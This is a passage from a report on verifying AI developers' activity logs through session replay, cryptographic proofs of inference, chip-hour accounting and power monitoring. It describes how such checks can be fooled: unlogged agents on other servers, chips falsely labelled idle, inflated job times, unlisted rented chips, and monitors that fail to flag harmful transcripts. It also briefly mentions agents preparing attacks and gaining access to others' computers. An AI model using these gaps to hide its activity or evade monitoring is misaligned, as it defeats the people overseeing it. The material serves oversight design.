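An agent's session is harder to check than a single answer because its transcript includes replies from websites and other software, which may have changed since the session. The auditor can feed the recorded replies back to the model, but this check works only if those replies are genuine. Only an outside record, such as the website's own server log, would confirm that. If a customer's contract forbids the developer from keeping transcripts, the auditor cannot rerun the session.

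As in earlier examples, checking a sample limits how much of the log could be false. Suppose the auditor picks 300 pieces of work, with longer jobs proportionately more likely to be chosen, and all of them match the logs. By the rule of three, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the logged chip time is false. For a developer that logs 228,000 chip-hours a day, that could still be 2,280 chip-hours a day.

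Repeating logged work cannot reveal missing entries. But it does make covering hidden work with invented entries risky for a developer, which matters for the chip accounts described below. The auditor should also time each repeat, because a developer could log a real ten-hour job as taking twenty hours and use the other ten for something else.

### Cryptographic proofs of what a model produced

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a developer show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a hash-like value that ties it to specific weights, and then produces a proof for each answer. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check the proof.

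Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a company claims this result:

```
| 1  2 |     | 5  6 |     | 19  22 |
| 3  4 |  ×  | 7  8 |  =  | 43  50 |
```

The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and uses them to combine the columns of the answer, which gives 1 × 19 + 2 × 22 = 63 and 1 × 43 + 2 × 50 = 143. Combining the columns of the second table the same way gives 17 and 23. Multiplying the first table by those gives 1 × 17 + 2 × 23 = 63 and 3 × 17 + 4 × 23 = 143, so the claim passes. If the company had claimed 51 instead of 50, the second row would have given 145 and the check would have failed. For large tables, this takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication, and if the random numbers come from a large enough range, a false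 result almost never passes. Proof systems extend the idea to an entire model and use cryptography to hide the tables from the checker.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and other organisations. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to slow AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters:

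| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
| Storing a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of about 1,000 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Chip time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

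*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds. That is still 72 times the normal chip time, so no developer would prove every answer. Proving a random 0.1% of answers would add about 7% to the chip time, provided the developer stored the data needed to prove each answer until the regulator chose which ones to check.

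The regulator would have to trust the checking software, but not the developer or the chip maker. Anthropic wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's main security properties, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, the verified protocol and the working code match. For a regulator, the most serious mistakes would be in the code that checks proofs, because they could let a false proof pass. Mistakes in the code that produces proofs would be more likely to make a proof fail or leak something about the weights.

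A more basic difficulty is that the proofs apply to exact whole-number arithmetic, while developers normally run models with arithmetic that rounds. *Sable* therefore requires the developer to serve a whole-number version of the model. Song argues that this version diverges from the normal one on long texts, so an honest company might be unable to prove that its model produced the answer it gave.

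Song's own prototype leaves the normal model running and checks random parts of the calculation, allowing for rounding. It took 450 seconds of chip time to prove output from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is far smaller than frontier models. With its default settings, the prototype accepts an answer even if the company skipped just under half of the computation. Lowering that tolerance to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation.

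Methods with weaker guarantees can run much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a whole calculation and then reveals a small part of it. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. The method is faster because it replaces cryptographic assumptions with the assumption that different models' internal values are distinguishable. That may be enough to deter a company from swapping in a cheaper model, but a regulator would want to know how well it holds against someone trying to defeat it.

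These checks do not show that the log is complete. Song states that a proof shows that the company holds a valid record of the computation, but not which chip did the work. A developer could attach a valid proof to every logged answer while running an unlogged agent on another server. Constantin mentions that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a company's chips were serving approved models, but they would also need to know what else those chips were doing.

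### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting compares the work in the logs with the work the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it as a way for a data centre to show that too little capacity is left over for a violation. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips running all day, and its logs explain 228,000 chip-hours:

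supply = 10,000 × 24 = 240,000 chip-hours

unexplained = 240,000 − 228,000 = 12,000 chip-hours, or 5%

The missing 12,000 chip-hours equal 500 chips running for 24 hours, but those chips might have been switched off. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing power and publish an audited breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. The breakdown has a separate category for idle chips, such as spares, machines under repair and new racks not yet in use. The paper's illustrative example has 7% of capacity idle. At that rate, the developer here would have 16,800 idle chip-hours, more than enough to explain the gap.

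Someone could also hide work by labeling the chips that run it "idle", so the regulator needs a way to check that label. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests an electricity meter on the power supply to each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. If an idle chip draws 100 watts and a busy one 700, then 500 idle chips use 1,200 kilowatt-hours a day and 500 busy ones use 8,400. Meters on individual servers would show that difference clearly. On a single meter for the whole site, the difference would be less than 5% of the total, and changes in cooling or workload could mask it.

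#### Errors in the accounts

If the logged total could be wrong by 2% in either direction, the gap is between about 7,400 and 16,600 chip-hours. Dean and Larsen think that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. For this developer, 6% of the total supply would be 14,400 chip-hours, which is larger than the gap.

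Some errors come from counting operations that the developer's declaration leaves out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run declared as 10²⁵ operations, for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeated some calculations to save memory. A regulator who counted every operation would find a third of the chips' work unexplained, although nobody had cheated. A regulator can also misjudge how efficiently the chips worked. Honest companies may be unable to account for all their capacity if the regulator assumes high efficiency, while assuming low efficiency lets a dishonest company run its chips harder than expected and use the extra capacity without declaring it.

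Electrical measurements might show what kind of work a chip is doing, as well as whether it is busy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a monitor that compares a chip's current with reference recordings of declared work. With complete references, the monitor detected all 188 episodes in which undeclared work ran alongside declared work. In another test, the references omitted some of the declared work, but the researchers still used idle periods to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. A regulator using such a monitor would need to run its own undeclared jobs periodically to confirm that the alarm still works.

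#### Small agents and unknown chips

Even when accounts are accurate, a large hidden training run is easier to detect from them than one badly behaved agent. The longest run in Anthropic's break-ins involved 34 hours of active work. If it had been alone on an eight-chip server, it would have used 272 chip-hours, about 0.1% of what this developer's chips supply in a day. The 12,000 unexplained chip-hours could include 44 such runs. In practice, one server handles many sessions at once, so each run's share would be even smaller.

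An auditor has to match individual records to find smaller pieces of work. Dean and Larsen's proposed log would help because each entry for a monitor would point to the work it monitored. An auditor could then test a developer's coverage claim directly by listing every session that no monitor entry points to and calculating those sessions' share of the logged chip-hours.

The accounts also depend on the count of 10,000 chips being complete. If the developer rents another 1,000 from a cloud company and leaves them out, it has 24,000 more chip-hours a day and its accounts still balance. Dean and Larsen list outside computing power among the loopholes that worry them most, and warn that a company can exploit it without explicit deception. A regulator could compare the developer's list of chips with manufacturers' sales records, cloud contracts, invoices and electricity use. Those sources should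 reveal a large cluster, but they might not reveal a few servers at a partner company or an agent that has gained access to someone else's computers.

### What is ready to use

In December 2026, a regulator could buy some of the components but not a complete system:

| Method | Available now | Still a prototype or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Processors that sign a list of running programs | A logging program that a regulator has approved for use across a frontier developer |
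| Repeated computation | TOPLOC, where the checker has the weights and the prompt | Routine independent repeats of a frontier developer's agent sessions |
| Cryptographic proofs | Research code for open models | Affordable proofs for frontier models as developers normally run them |
| Compute accounting | Job records and electricity meters | Audited accounts of all chip use, and recognising work from electrical current |

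*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use and finds that 15 are based on commercial technology. This readiness assumes a cooperative company, and the paper rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, similarly concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verifying treaties aren't ready to deploy.

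A regulator overseeing one company under domestic law has an easier task than a government checking a foreign rival. It could require the company to declare its chips, send inspectors to the site and penalise false accounts, if the legislature gave it those powers. It could reasonably start with an audited list of chips with daily totals of logged and idle hours, followed by reruns of randomly chosen logged work. Cryptographic proofs could wait until they require less computation.

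### Verdicts and decisions

Attestation, repeating the computation, and cryptographic proofs can check whether a log matches what the software did, but not whether the monitor's labels were correct. If a monitor labeled an agent's transcript harmless when the agent was preparing an attack, attestation would confirm that the approved monitor was running, repeating the computation would produce the same wrong label, and a cryptographic proof would confirm that the monitor had produced it. Whether the label was correct depends on what the transcript means, so someone has to read it or test the monitor on cases with known answers.

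For the first developer in the earlier example, matching chip use to monitoring records could reveal the unmonitored fifth of its activity, where eight incidents occurred. None of the checks in this section would detect the 16 incidents that the monitors read but did not flag.

Staff decisions are even harder to verify this way, because a person deciding what to do about an alarm uses no AI chips. The log entry may be the same whether a reviewer closed a flag after three seconds or after an hour of careful reading. If an AI agent closed the flag, a proof could show which model made the decision, but an auditor would still have to review the case to find out whether anyone should have acted.
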